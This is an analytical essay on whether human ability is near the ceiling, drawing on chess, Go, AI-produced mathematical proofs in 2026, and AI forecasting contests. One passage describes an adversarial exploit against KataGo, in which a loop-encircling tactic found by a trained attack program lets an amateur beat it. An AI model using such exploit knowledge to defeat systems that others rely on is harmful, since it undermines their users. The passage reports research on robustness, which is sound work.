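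In a 2008 essay, *My Childhood Role Model*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that people misjudge the scale of intelligence because they deal socially only with other people. They imagine a line with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. He drew a longer line, with a mouse, a chimpanzee, the village idiot and Einstein all near the left-hand end. He placed the two men close together because all human brains share the same basic design, a reason he repeated in his later reply to Chollet, and said a chimpanzee couldn't tell them apart. In a book chapter from the same period, he wrote that there was no special reason for AIs to climb the scale and then "halt forever exactly on the human dot".

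Hofstadter saw the drawing at a conference in 2006 and said that Einstein should be far to the right. Yudkowsky was astonished, because he had been picturing minds the size of planets there. He admitted that these came from science fiction and that fiction isn't evidence. A reader of *SEQ RERUN My Childhood Role Model* objected to where the drawing put the lower end of the human range, since some people with profound disabilities are probably less able than an average chimpanzee.

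If the human range is tiny, a machine that improves steadily should cross it quickly. AI Impacts, a research group, has collected data for testing this. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) covers StarCraft, a strategy video game, and AI Impacts (2020) also gives a figure for ImageNet, a test of naming what is in a photograph.

| Task | From | To | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
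| Chess | Beginner | Better than any human | About 49 years (1957–2006) |
| Go | Beginner | Better than any human | More than 30 years (before 1987 to 2017) |
| StarCraft | Beginner | High professional | About 21 years |
| ImageNet | Untrained person | Trained person | 3 years |

In all three games, programs took decades to go from beginner level to the level of the best humans. Someone who saw a chess program beat a beginner in 1957 and expected it to beat the world champion soon afterwards would have waited most of a lifetime. Only image recognition fits the prediction that programs cross the human range quickly, and the range in that case runs only from an untrained person to a trained one.

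The chess figures support Yudkowsky's view that machines would not stop at the human level. Programs went from a rating of about 800 in 1957 to 2902 in 2006, a gain of 43 points a year. Over the next fourteen years they gained another 656 points, or 47 a year. The 1957 rating is poorly documented, but nothing in the record suggests that progress slowed at the human level.

Yudkowsky could also say that chess doesn't test his claim about the size of the human range. A beginner differs from a champion mostly in practice, and Einstein might have lost to a well-trained village idiot. The time machines took to cross the range also depends on how much money and effort people put into them, and a range can be small compared with what is possible and still take decades to cross. But chess gives no support to the idea that the human range is tiny. On the Elo scale, that range covers about 2,100 points,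 roughly three times the distance from the human record to the best engine of 2020, though this comparison may understate the room above humans because draws squeeze ratings together at the top.

### Human–machine teams and hidden weaknesses

For some years after Deep Blue, a person working with an engine could beat an engine working alone. Kasparov promoted this kind of play from 1998 as "advanced chess". In 2005 a website held a tournament open to any combination of people and computers. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers, ahead of grandmasters who were also using engines. They were good at choosing which positions the engines should examine and which engine to trust when the engines disagreed.

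The advantage depended on engines having faults that a person could spot. Better engines have fewer of them, so the advantage was weaker evidence than some people thought that humans would always have something to add. Today even a grandmaster who overrules the engine usually chooses a worse move. In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and may use engines, and the vast majority of games are now draws. This leaves people little chance to show that they improve on the machine, although it doesn't prove that they never do.

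People can still find errors in the best Go programs. Shin sometimes says that a move KataGo recommends is wrong and explains which move he thinks is better. Volunteers also collect positions that KataGo misjudges for its developers to train it on.

Tony Wang and his colleagues found a more surprising weakness by training a program specifically to beat KataGo. The program learned to surround one of KataGo's groups of stones with a slowly growing loop. KataGo did not respond until it was too late, although a fairly experienced human would have seen the danger. The program otherwise played poorly. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, used the same tactic to win 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

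KataGo's developers trained it on such positions, and Morse says that the obvious versions of the trick no longer work. He expects that many other weaknesses remain, most of them harder for people to understand. A program can therefore be far stronger than any human against normal opponents and still lose to an amateur who knows its weakness. This matters to anyone who relies on a machine that others want to defeat, such as a bank that uses one to detect fraud. But it doesn't show that humans have reached the limit of skill at Go, because a flaw in KataGo doesn't make anyone better at the game, and Shin didn't use the trick in his match.

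### Beyond the board

Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, repeat his complaint that people play chess poorly, writing that Carlsen is good only compared with other people and that humans in general are bad at the game. The first claim is fair, but the second depends on whether one looks at who wins or at how well they play. Games turn small differences in skill into large differences in results, since half a point is enough to win at Go. Shin's 18.5-point handicap was worth about 5% of the board, yet he thought he had no chance without it. In most work, a small advantage in skill makes only a small difference to results. A doctor whose diagnoses are right 5% more often than a colleague's helps somewhat more patients, but patients still benefit from seeing the colleague.

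A common objection to drawing wider lessons from games is that they suit machines unusually well, because a program can practise against itself millions of times. Alexander replies that this explains how machines became so strong, but not why there was so much room above the best humans. He's right that these are separate questions. In chess and Go, centuries of study, strong competition and great talent left people well short of the best possible play. This is good evidence against assuming, without a further reason, that human experts in any other difficult field must be close to the best possible performance.

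Results in chess and Go don't show how far performance in other fields can exceed that of the best humans. Neither game involves chance or hidden information, so irreducible uncertainty doesn't limit performance as it may in forecasting. Everyone also agrees on who won a game of chess, whereas two clients can disagree about whether the same architect's plans for a house are good.

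## Mathematics and the claim that machines trained on human text cannot surpass humans

The best chess and Go programs learned by playing against themselves, so human examples did not limit them. A language model begins by learning to predict text that people wrote. Given the start of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next word, and training adjusts the model to make the actual next word more probable. This seems to imply that the model can only learn to write as people do, and that its ability should level off near theirs. If this imitation argument works, it applies to only one way of building machines, but most of today's leading AI systems start out this way.

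David Silver, who led the development of AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made a careful version of the argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They granted that imitation can reproduce many human abilities to a competent level, but thought that imitation alone "likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" in many important subjects. A new theorem lies outside what people already understand, so existing human writing doesn't contain it. In *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, Crouse (2025) quotes their warning that in mathematics, coding and science, the knowledge that models can extract from human data is approaching a limit. Silver and Sutton expected AI to go further, and wanted it to learn from the results of its own actions, as AlphaGo's successors had.

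Yann LeCun has a different reason for doubting language models, which a reader explains in a comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, a 2023 post by Eliezer Yudkowsky. A model treats the words it has already written as if a person had written them. Suppose that it is describing a chess game and writes that a player captured the queen when nobody did. Chess books rarely contain that kind of mistake, so the model is now continuing a text unlike those it learned from, and further mistakes become more likely. Long answers are risky even without this effect. If each step has a 99.9% chance of being right and the model can't repair a mistake, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps without one is:

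0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

For 10,000 steps it is less than 1 in 20,000. People make mistakes too, but they correct many of them, so the argument depends on machines being unable to do the same.

### Predicting can be harder than writing

Yudkowsky answered the imitation argument in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* by arguing that predicting what somebody writes can take more ability than writing it. For example, someone who picks the prime numbers 53 and 61 can easily multiply them and write "3,233 = 53 × 61". Someone who sees only "3,233 =" and has to predict the rest must find the two primes. If the primes were hundreds of digits long, a computer could still multiply them in a fraction of a second, but finding them from their product would take it far longer than anyone could wait.

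People also write down things that they could not have predicted, such as the results of experiments. *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, a page that accompanies Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the example of the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who recorded the position of Mars night after night in the late 1500s without finding the laws that govern its path. A model trained to predict the next entry in his journal would do better if it worked out those laws, so training would favour any part of the model that did so, even though Brahe himself did not know them.

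This shows that text prediction keeps rewarding ability beyond the human level, but not that real models acquire it. The same page mentions studies in which language models trained on the paths of orbiting bodies failed to apply Newton's mechanics, presumably because they had found rules of thumb that predicted well enough. One reader of Yudkowsky's post objected that models of realistic size may never predict accurately enough for these hard cases to matter.

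A model might also be capable of more than its output shows. When it is predicting Brahe's journal, the best continuation is another position of Mars, even if the model could write down the laws of planetary motion. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, an earlier discussion of the same question, includes the idea of getting around this by giving the model a heading that announces a thoroughly verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, and letting it continue. But most texts making this claim have contained a faulty proof, so a good predictor might well write another one.

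Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback, raised a related doubt in a reply to *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. He agreed that a text predictor could eventually become much smarter than people, but he thought the training goal did not determine where its most useful thinking would come from. If a model forecasts the news better when it first writes out a human analyst's reasoning, much of its ability depends on the human reasoning it has copied. Developers may therefore need something besides text prediction to get abilities beyond the human level from a model.

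### Mistakes that cancel out

A model learns from many people, and a group can outperform each of its members. If 101 people answer a yes-or-no question, each with a 60% chance of being right, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But people often share mistakes, such as the belief that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If a misconception lowers each person's chance of being right to 40%, the majority is right only about 2% of the time, and adding more people lowers that chance further.

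In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could benefit from this effect. They trained small language models on games from the chess site Lichess, recorded as lists of moves with the final result. They didn't tell the models the rules or the players' ratings. One model learned only from players rated up to 1000, a second from players up to 1300, and a third from players up to 1500. Each then played 300 games against weakened versions of the engine Stockfish.

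The results depended on the models' temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most probable choice. If a model gives three moves probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, it plays them at those rates at temperature 1. Close to temperature 0, it plays the 50% move almost every time. Zhang and colleagues proved for a simplified case that a model at temperature 1 can't outperform the best person it learned from, because its expected result is an average of the results of everyone it learned from. Near temperature 0, the model behaves like a majority vote among those people.

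At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. Under the Elo formula, a 500-point lead gives an expected score of about 95%, so the first model should easily beat any of the players it learned from. Compared with its moves at temperature 1, its moves at 0.001 raised its estimated chance of winning by only about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. A weak player may play reasonably well until one bad blunder, and the vote removes blunders that only a few players would make.

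The model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did no better than the best of them. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because stronger players vary less in their moves. A player rated 1000 may play like a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500 player doesn't play like a 2000 player who makes random mistakes. If 1500 players all lack the same knowledge, a vote among them can't supply it. Zhang and colleagues wrote that their results gave no evidence that a model could find solutions that human experts could not.

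*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied other ways for a model to surpass its sources, using simulated experts who wrote about fictional people and places. When 100 experts each knew only 20% of the facts and had different false beliefs about the rest, the model still answered more than 80% of questions correctly, because the right answer kept recurring among scattered wrong ones. A model can also overcome shared misconceptions if experts write mostly about what they know, as lawyers write more about law than other people do.

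The remaining way is to combine knowledge. If one expert knows which firm a woman works for and another knows which city the firm is in, a model trained on what both have written can infer which city she works in. Mathematicians often make progress this way, applying a method from one field to a problem in another. A model trained on text from every field may find combinations no specialist would think of, and could prove something new using only ideas people had already written down.

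### Rewards for correct proofs

Mathematics suits reinforcement learning well because computers can check proofs. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a person or a machine writes a proof as code, and a checker accepts it only if every step follows. If a model makes a hundred attempts to prove a theorem and the checker accepts three, training makes the model more likely to use the steps in those three, even if no person has ever used them. The improved model can then try harder theorems. Silver and Sutton cite AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated 100 million more.

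The method requires some initial ability, since a model that never succeeds receives no rewards to learn from. Models usually get that ability from human text. But Genewein and colleagues report that later stages of training, which often include reinforcement learning, have begun to use as much computation as text prediction, or more. The imitation argument therefore describes only part of how the leading models learn. Checking also addresses LeCun's worry about accumulating errors, because a system can discard a step that fails and try another.

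### Three problems that experts had not solved

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft and forecast the weather. For a long time nobody knew whether a smooth flow that obeys the equations could ever reach infinite speed, which mathematicians call a blow-up. No real fluid can do this, so a blow-up would mean the equations sometimes fail to describe real fluids. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that a smooth flow stays smooth for at least a short time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling what happens after that, and listed four results that would count. Two of them allow a smooth outside force to push the fluid.

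On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that such a push can cause a blow-up. Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'* reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked on the problem for 88 hours. After about 50 hours, they found a blow-up in the Euler equations, a simpler version of Navier–Stokes without friction, and then turned to the full equations. They exchanged 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens (words or parts of words), which would have cost a customer $15 million. Lean then checked the proof. If errors simply accumulated, the agents could not have reached a correct proof after writing so much text.

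Human mathematicians had already shown that the approach was promising. According to the Hindustan Times' *Prof, OpenAI spar as headway made in Millennium Problem*, most people who studied blow-up ignored the version with an outside push. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa spent years showing that a gentle, precisely shaped push could make a fluid break down. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, built on their work in a private collaboration, with help from Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's coding tool Codex. By August they had proved that blow-up can occur in the Euler equations with an outside push. The mathematician Terence Tao wrote on 7 September that they were close enough to the prize problem that finishing it looked feasible.

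Buckmaster published the pair's work hours before OpenAI's announcement. He said OpenAI had taken up the problem only after hearing about his work, and had twice asked him to drop Alpöge as co-author because Alpöge worked for a competitor. He also claimed his sessions with Codex had influenced OpenAI's direction, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's breakthrough solution for the elusive Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy* (2026). Sébastien Bubeck, the OpenAI researcher he named, called the allegations "false and inflammatory". Howlett (2026) reports in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* that OpenAI denied them all. Washenko (2026) reports in *What's going on with OpenAI and the Navier-Stokes controversy?* that OpenAI will not claim the prize.

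The proof is correct whoever had the idea first. If Buckmaster is right, the agents had a human hint about where to look, which makes the result weaker evidence that AI can choose a good line of research, though still strong evidence that it can carry one out. The agents' blow-up for the Euler equations needed no external force, so it went further than what Buckmaster and Alpöge had published. In November the pair went further too, releasing a heavily AI-assisted proof that Navier–Stokes can blow up without external force, as Tao (2026) reported in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*.

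The second problem concerns two calculations that look almost the same. For a square table of numbers with a and b in the top row and c and d below them, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Larger tables follow a similar pattern with many more products. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* notes that a 13-by-13 table has more than six billion products. A well-known shortcut gives its determinant in a couple thousand steps, but nobody had found a similar one for the permanent. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that no such shortcut exists, which mathematicians write as VP ≠ VNP.

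On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proofs that Valiant was right. As the table grows, the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. An AI system couldn't have proved this by trying possible shortcuts one by one, because there are infinitely many to rule out. Both companies supplied Lean versions. According to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), three independently written checkers accepted Anthropic's. Valiant had posed the problem and supplied its definitions, and mathematicians had been trying to solve it with geometry since 2001.

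When a globe spins, its axis stays in place. Mathematicians call a line like this, or a plane or its higher-dimensional counterpart, an invariant subspace. The invariant subspace problem is whether every well-behaved transformation of a Hilbert space, which extends ordinary geometry to infinitely many dimensions, has one other than the central point alone and the whole space. Per Enflo and Charles Read found transformations without such a subspace in other infinite-dimensional spaces, which have lengths but no angles.

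On 2 December 2026, Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by Claude, showing that such transformations exist in Hilbert space too. CafeF's *AI tuyên bố giải được bài toán bế tắc hàng chục năm* (2026) explains that Claude built one as the limit of transformations on larger and larger finite spaces, joined by very small adjustments. The idea started from an OpenAI manuscript of 27 September that solved a weaker version of the problem. Claude read it on 5 November and had a proof by 14 November.

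Anthropic's researchers read the argument and confirmed it, and Lean checked a 3,640-line version. A checker can't tell whether the formal statement expresses the famous problem or an easier one, so somebody has to compare them. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) found that the statement matched the original problem. It also rebuilt the proof and ran it through three checkers. Enflo and C. W. Neville had each posted a paper in 2023 that reached the opposite conclusion. Claude's counterexample means that both papers contain errors, though Claude's paper doesn't identify them.

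These results refute the claim that a machine that starts from human text can't outdo the best human mathematicians, at least at proving or disproving conjectures that people have already stated. They are consistent with the view of Silver and Sutton, who were writing about imitation alone and expected machines that learned from experience to go further.

The machines' advantage comes partly from the amount of work they can do. OpenAI's 10,000 agents worked a total of 880,000 hours, or about 440 years for someone who works 2,000 hours a year. But Claude spent nine days on the invariant subspace problem, and the proof was short. The formula that Alpöge and Claude used to disprove the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026 was also short. SciTechDaily's *AI Helps Crack an 87-Year-Old Math Conjecture With One Tiny Formula* notes that it fitted into a single social media post. Both answers were short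 enough for people to write down and check, so length does not explain why people had not found them.

It is less clear whether AI has formed new concepts. Alexander Lerchner suspects that systems trained on human concepts cannot do so. People had posed all of these problems in terms they had defined themselves. Root.cz reports that several of the November results rely on a shared framework based on the geometry of tensors (tables of numbers that can have more than two dimensions), and suggests that AI is creating new general tools for mathematics. That would count against Lerchner's view, but mathematicians will have to study the framework to find out how much of it is new and how much recombines older ideas.

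### Solving a problem and understanding the answer

A machine proof of something experts couldn't prove counts against the practical form of the endpoint claim. Only a proof that experts can't follow would count against the impossibility form. So far there is much better evidence for the first kind of proof.

A formal proof can be very long even when people understand the argument, because it spells out details that a mathematician would skip. Life.ru's *Нейросеть Claude заявила о решении математической задачи 47-летней давности* reports that the formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge presented in November, produced with Claude's help, runs to about 17 million lines. Reading it at one line every ten seconds, eight hours each working day, would take more than 20 years. But Claude's formal version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, according to NDTV, even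 though a person first proved that theorem in the 1990s and specialists understand how the proof works.

A proof can also be hard to follow because it is badly written. Tom's Hardware reports that Buckmaster called the AI-written proof of his result with Alpöge "the most horrendous" he had seen, and meant to rewrite it. In the case of VP ≠ VNP, experts have had little time to study the proof, which no human mathematician had checked when Anthropic published it. RBC-Ukraine's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків* reports that Tom Gur of Cambridge called the progress unprecedented, and adds that researchers need time to study the proofs and see where else the methods might apply. If specialists still could not follow one of these proofs after years of study and several attempts to rewrite it, that would be some evidence of a limit on human understanding.

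An answer that is easy to check may also teach people very little. The Jacobian conjecture said that a certain kind of function always has an inverse of the same kind, and a single counterexample disproved it. The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery* quotes the mathematician Andrew Blumberg as saying that the counterexample's formula "tells us essentially nothing" except that there are a great many such functions. Machines can search through them more easily than people can. Mathematicians now know that the conjecture is false, but they may still want to know why it fails and which functions it holds for.

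In September 2026, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, made a similar point in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but argued that companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark, because solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. The proxy worked fairly well when people solved the problems, since they usually had to understand a hard problem to solve it and could then explain it to others. A machine can solve the same problem without adding much to anyone's understanding.

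By the medallists' standard, a comparison between AI and people would also have to measure how well they explain their proofs. A proof checker can check whether an argument is correct, but not whether it helps a reader see why the theorem is true or solve the next problem. This makes it harder to reward a model for good explanations than for correct proofs. The results of autumn 2026 don't show whether AI explains mathematics better than the best mathematicians do. But this doesn't give people a lasting advantage, because a machine could also learn to explain its work well.

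Mathematicians could fall behind even if they were able to understand every proof. OpenAI published nine more mathematical papers the day after its proof of VP ≠ VNP. If a specialist needs a month to absorb a result and machines produce several a day, people will understand a shrinking share of what is known. David Deutsch, who thinks that people can understand anything that has an explanation, could accept this, since someone with enough time could still learn any particular part.

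## Predicting events and persuading people: are the best humans near the limit?

Election results, unlike mathematical proofs and chess games, depend partly on luck. A scandal that nobody has uncovered yet can decide an election, so even a perfect reasoner would sometimes predict the wrong winner. If people are near the limit of possible performance anywhere, we should expect it to be on tasks like this. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor took this view in April 2025, in one of the more careful recent defences of the practical form of the endpoint claim. They also made two predictions, and forecasting contests have begun to test one of them.

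### Why most tasks may be unlike chess

In slides for a talk on the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan lists three limits on human ability, with an example of each. Chess players face a computational limit, so a machine that can examine more positions will beat them. Writers face an intrinsic limit, which presumably means that the task leaves little room for improvement. An email that clearly tells a colleague when a meeting starts can't be made ten times better, however clever the writer is. Medical researchers face a limit of knowledge. Nobody can work out by thought alone whether a new drug will damage the liver, so even a brilliant researcher has to run a trial.

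More computing power removes the obstacle in chess but helps much less with the other two. That fits his and Kapoor's view that most tasks aren't like chess, and that on many of them people are already close to the limit set by chance.

"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will not "meaningfully outperform" trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the people work in teams and use simple automated tools. It makes the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interest. It puts no figure on "meaningfully", so it is hard to say how large a lead would prove either prediction wrong.

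The view about forecasting is older than the essay. When Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI Snake Oil* in 2024, Narayanan wrote that the nature of human behaviour makes the future hard to predict, and that better technology doesn't change this. He credited much of the idea to the sociologist Matt Salganik. Kapoor was still defending the essay's general framework in May 2026.

In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens replies with the example of protein folding, the problem of working out a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. Accuracy had stuck at about 40% before Google DeepMind's AlphaFold raised it to about 90%, so the earlier limit was human rather than irreducible. This is a good reason to doubt that most tasks leave little room for improvement, but it does little to weaken the claim about elections, because a protein usually has a definite shape for a program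 to find, while next year's election doesn't yet have a winner.

### What a perfect forecaster would score

Researchers can separate bad luck from bad judgment with the Brier score, a common measure of forecast error. For a yes-or-no question, it is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0. Lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

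Suppose that an event's true chance is 70%. A forecaster who knows this and says 70% scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, so the expected score is:

0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21

No forecast can do better on average. Someone who says 60% can expect:

0.7 × 0.16 + 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.22

In general, if q is the true chance and p is the forecast:

expected score = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term is the irreducible uncertainty, and only the second depends on skill. Here a forecaster who is off by ten percentage points scores only 0.01 worse than a perfect one. Luck affects scores much more than that, so it would take more than 300 such questions to show with reasonable confidence that the perfect forecaster was better.

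We can't use the formula to work out how close people are to the limit, because nobody knows the true chances. A good track record doesn't show this either. Suppose a forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 70% chance, and exactly 70 happen. The forecasts look perfect, and the score is 0.21. But somebody better informed might have been able to separate the events into fifty with a 95% chance and fifty with a 45% chance. That person could expect a better score of about 0.15, so part of what looked like chance to the first forecaster was ignorance.

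In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor draw a similar distinction between risks. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was already on a course that would either hit or miss, and further measurements settled which. Narayanan and Kapoor think a 10% estimate of the risk of nuclear war in the next decade would mostly reflect events that have yet to happen, so further observation is unlikely to settle whether a war will happen.

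Some systems are almost completely unpredictable. AI Impacts' *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball* calculates that uncertainty about a pinball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a round bumper. After twelve bounces, an error the width of an atom has grown to the size of a bumper, since 5¹² is about 244 million. Measuring the ball's starting position five times more precisely would let someone predict just one more bounce, so even a far more intelligent player would face nearly the same limit.

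How much a better analyst could improve an election forecast depends on how far away the vote is. The day before, most people have made up their minds, and much of the uncertainty comes from polling errors, which a better analyst might correct. Five years before, nobody may know who the candidates will be.

### The small lead of prediction markets

In a prediction market, people bet on future events, and the prices show how likely they think each event is. Enthusiasm for these markets was high in the 2000s. *Prediction Without Markets*, a 2010 study by Sharad Goel, Daniel Reeves and colleagues, compared them with simpler methods for predicting American football, baseball and the box-office takings of films. The markets' errors were only about 3% smaller than those of simple statistical models for sport, and about 6% smaller for films.

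In *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* (AGI Friday, July 2026), Reeves used this result to argue that there is little room to improve on the best human forecasters. He thinks most questions people care about are about as hard as predicting next month's weather. For example, a match between two top teams is nearly a coin toss. Knowing which team is at home helps a little, and studying the players' social media posts might help a tiny bit more, but almost nothing else would improve the forecast. He expects AI to become only "slightly superhuman" at forecasting in the next couple of years, but allows that a true superintelligence might be different.

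Scott Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten that the same numbers can look large. On the study's measure of error, a football model that used each team's record of wins and losses did 0.8 points better than one that used only which team was at home. The market improved on the better model by another 0.4 points, half as much as the gain from knowing which teams were playing and how good they were. For films, the simple model already used the number of screens that would show a film and the number of people who had searched for it online. That is enough to tell a blockbuster from a small independent film, so it would be hard for anyone to improve on the model dramatically.

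Alexander also argues that sport is unusually hard to predict because leagues try to keep it that way. Goel, Reeves and colleagues had anticipated this objection and looked separately at football games between a winning team and a losing one. In those games, the market's error was 13.0 and the error of the model based on wins and losses was 13.5, so the market's lead was still small. But even these games have much less certain outcomes than many political questions. The worst team in a league might have a 10% chance of beating the best, while the chance that the United States will bomb Canada next month is far below 1%.

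Alexander's best evidence is a comparison of Brier scores. In the sports data, the market beat a constant forecast of 50% by 0.04. On the forecasting site Metaculus, where most questions concern geopolitics, professional forecasters beat that baseline by 0.13. Professionals have therefore already removed about three times as much uncertainty as one would think possible from the sports data.

This shows that a limit found in sport doesn't apply to politics, but not where the political limit is. Since always saying 50% scores 0.25, the professionals' score must be about 0.12. Some of that comes from chance and some from error that a better mind could remove, and the dispute is about the proportions.

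The 2010 study can't settle this even for sport, because it compared existing methods only with one another, not with the best possible forecast. Polls, models and markets could have nearly the same error because they are all close to a common ceiling, or because they all rely on the same public information. Alexander reports one result that favours Reeves. He had an AI agent repeat the study with recent sports bets, and it found almost the same small gap even though the markets had grown enormously. However, he couldn't follow the agent's reasoning and doesn't vouch for the result.

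### Alexander's three estimates

Alexander then tried to estimate the limit by taking a past improvement and asking what AI would score if it surpassed the best people by the same amount. He used a scale on which always saying 50% scores about −20, the early language model GPT-4 scores 0 and a perfect forecaster would score about 100. Professional forecasters score about 35. Samotsvety, a team of exceptionally successful forecasters, might score 50, but that figure comes from the team's own publicity, and one of Alexander's reviewers thought 40 more realistic.

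His lowest estimate uses the 2010 study. If AI improves on the best people by as much as prediction markets improved on simple models, its score levels off at 56. This reasoning is weak because it uses one modest advance in sport and film to judge how far a different technology can go in politics, when Alexander had just argued that sport is a poor guide to politics.

He gets 65 by adding Samotsvety's 15-point lead over ordinary professionals to the team's claimed score of 50. The estimate therefore depends heavily on the team's own account of its record. If its real score is 40, the lead is 5 points and the same reasoning gives 45, which is less than the 50 Samotsvety claims.

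The highest estimate, about 85, comes from an analogy with chess. Since engines can give the best players a handicap of two to three pawns, Alexander assumes that top humans are three pawns short of perfect play. He reckons this is about three times the gap between a world champion and an average grandmaster, and he treats Samotsvety's lead over the professionals as equivalent to that gap. Three leads of 15 points would put the limit at 80 or 95, depending on whether they are added to the professionals' score or to Samotsvety's, so 85 is a rough figure even on his own assumptions. The larger problem is that chess involves no luck, so the distance between top players and perfect play can't be used to work out how much of the error in political forecasts is due to luck.

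Alexander offers these estimates roughly as guesses about what would be unsurprising, and they are best read that way. He calculates that when a prediction market gives a 50% chance to something that will in fact happen, the three hypothetical AI systems would on average give it 54%, 56% and 62%. If their probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that events they call 60% likely happen 60% of the time, these figures correspond to Brier scores of about 0.23, 0.22 and 0.19 on questions where the market stands at 50%, compared with 0.25 for the market.

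So Alexander and Reeves disagree less than they seem to. Alexander thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best human forecasters, but the smallest improvement he estimates would move a forecast by only four percentage points, which Reeves might well call slightly superhuman. Even that improvement could be worth a lot of money to a bank that makes thousands of decisions based on forecasts.

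Alexander and Reeves disagree more about what a plateau would mean. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander called forecasting a great test case. He thought that if AI levelled off at the ability of the best people, there might be something special about the human level, and Narayanan and Kapoor might also be right about persuasion and research. Reeves thinks this concedes far too much. He compares it to concluding that superintelligence is nothing to worry about because AI will never beat people at Candy Land, a children's board game that involves no skill. He expects AI to become vastly better than people at most things, but not at forecasting.

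Reeves has the stronger argument. If chance stops both people and machines at the same score, the limit comes from the questions and isn't evidence about human minds in particular. A plateau would give Narayanan and Kapoor some support by confirming one of their two examples, but they would still have to show that most important tasks resemble it. A large AI lead would weaken their case more than a plateau would strengthen it, because they chose forecasting as a case where they expected to be right.

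### Bots against professional forecasters

Researchers used to have good reasons to leave political forecasting to people. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* calls the field "algorithm-unfriendly" because much of the relevant evidence is hard to quantify and it is often unclear which past events are comparable. Language models can work from news reports instead of numbers, so the first obstacle is now much smaller.

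Since 2024 Metaculus has run tournaments for bots, AI systems that research a question and submit a forecast without human help. Ten professional forecasters, selected for their forecasting records, answer some of the same questions, and the bots can't see their answers. Metaculus combines the professionals' forecasts into one, using the median for yes-or-no questions. It does the same for the ten bots that did best on the questions the professionals didn't answer.

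A head-to-head score then compares the logarithms of the probabilities that the two teams gave the actual outcome. A negative score means the professionals did better. On a yes-or-no question, the bots would score about −20 if they gave the actual outcome 49% and the professionals gave it 60%.

| Tournament | Bots' average score against professionals | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
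| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | −28.6 to −11.4 |
| January–April 2026 | −1.3 | −4.9 to 2.4 |

For the first year the bots seemed to be making no progress, partly because Metaculus introduced multiple-choice and numerical questions in 2025, which the bots handled badly, and partly because the professionals were learning to work as a team. By spring 2026 the gap had nearly closed, and its confidence interval included zero, so the result didn't show that either team was better. Metaculus reports that the professionals did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but that when the bots won, they often won by more. Nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot. The bots were ahead on numerical questions and behind on the others, although there were too few questions of each type to draw firm conclusions.

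These tournaments are a fair test of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because Metaculus's professionals are trained people who work as a team and can use software. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of eleven analyses, notes that the professionals had won every comparison up to the time of writing. The prediction has therefore held so far, but the bots closed nearly all of a large gap within a year.

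A bot has now won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest of about fifty questions that anyone can enter. In the spring 2026 Cup, people took the first two places and a system from the start-up Preseen came third. In July, Metaculus users gave a bot only a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. AI systems took the top two places in September, the first time one had won, AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

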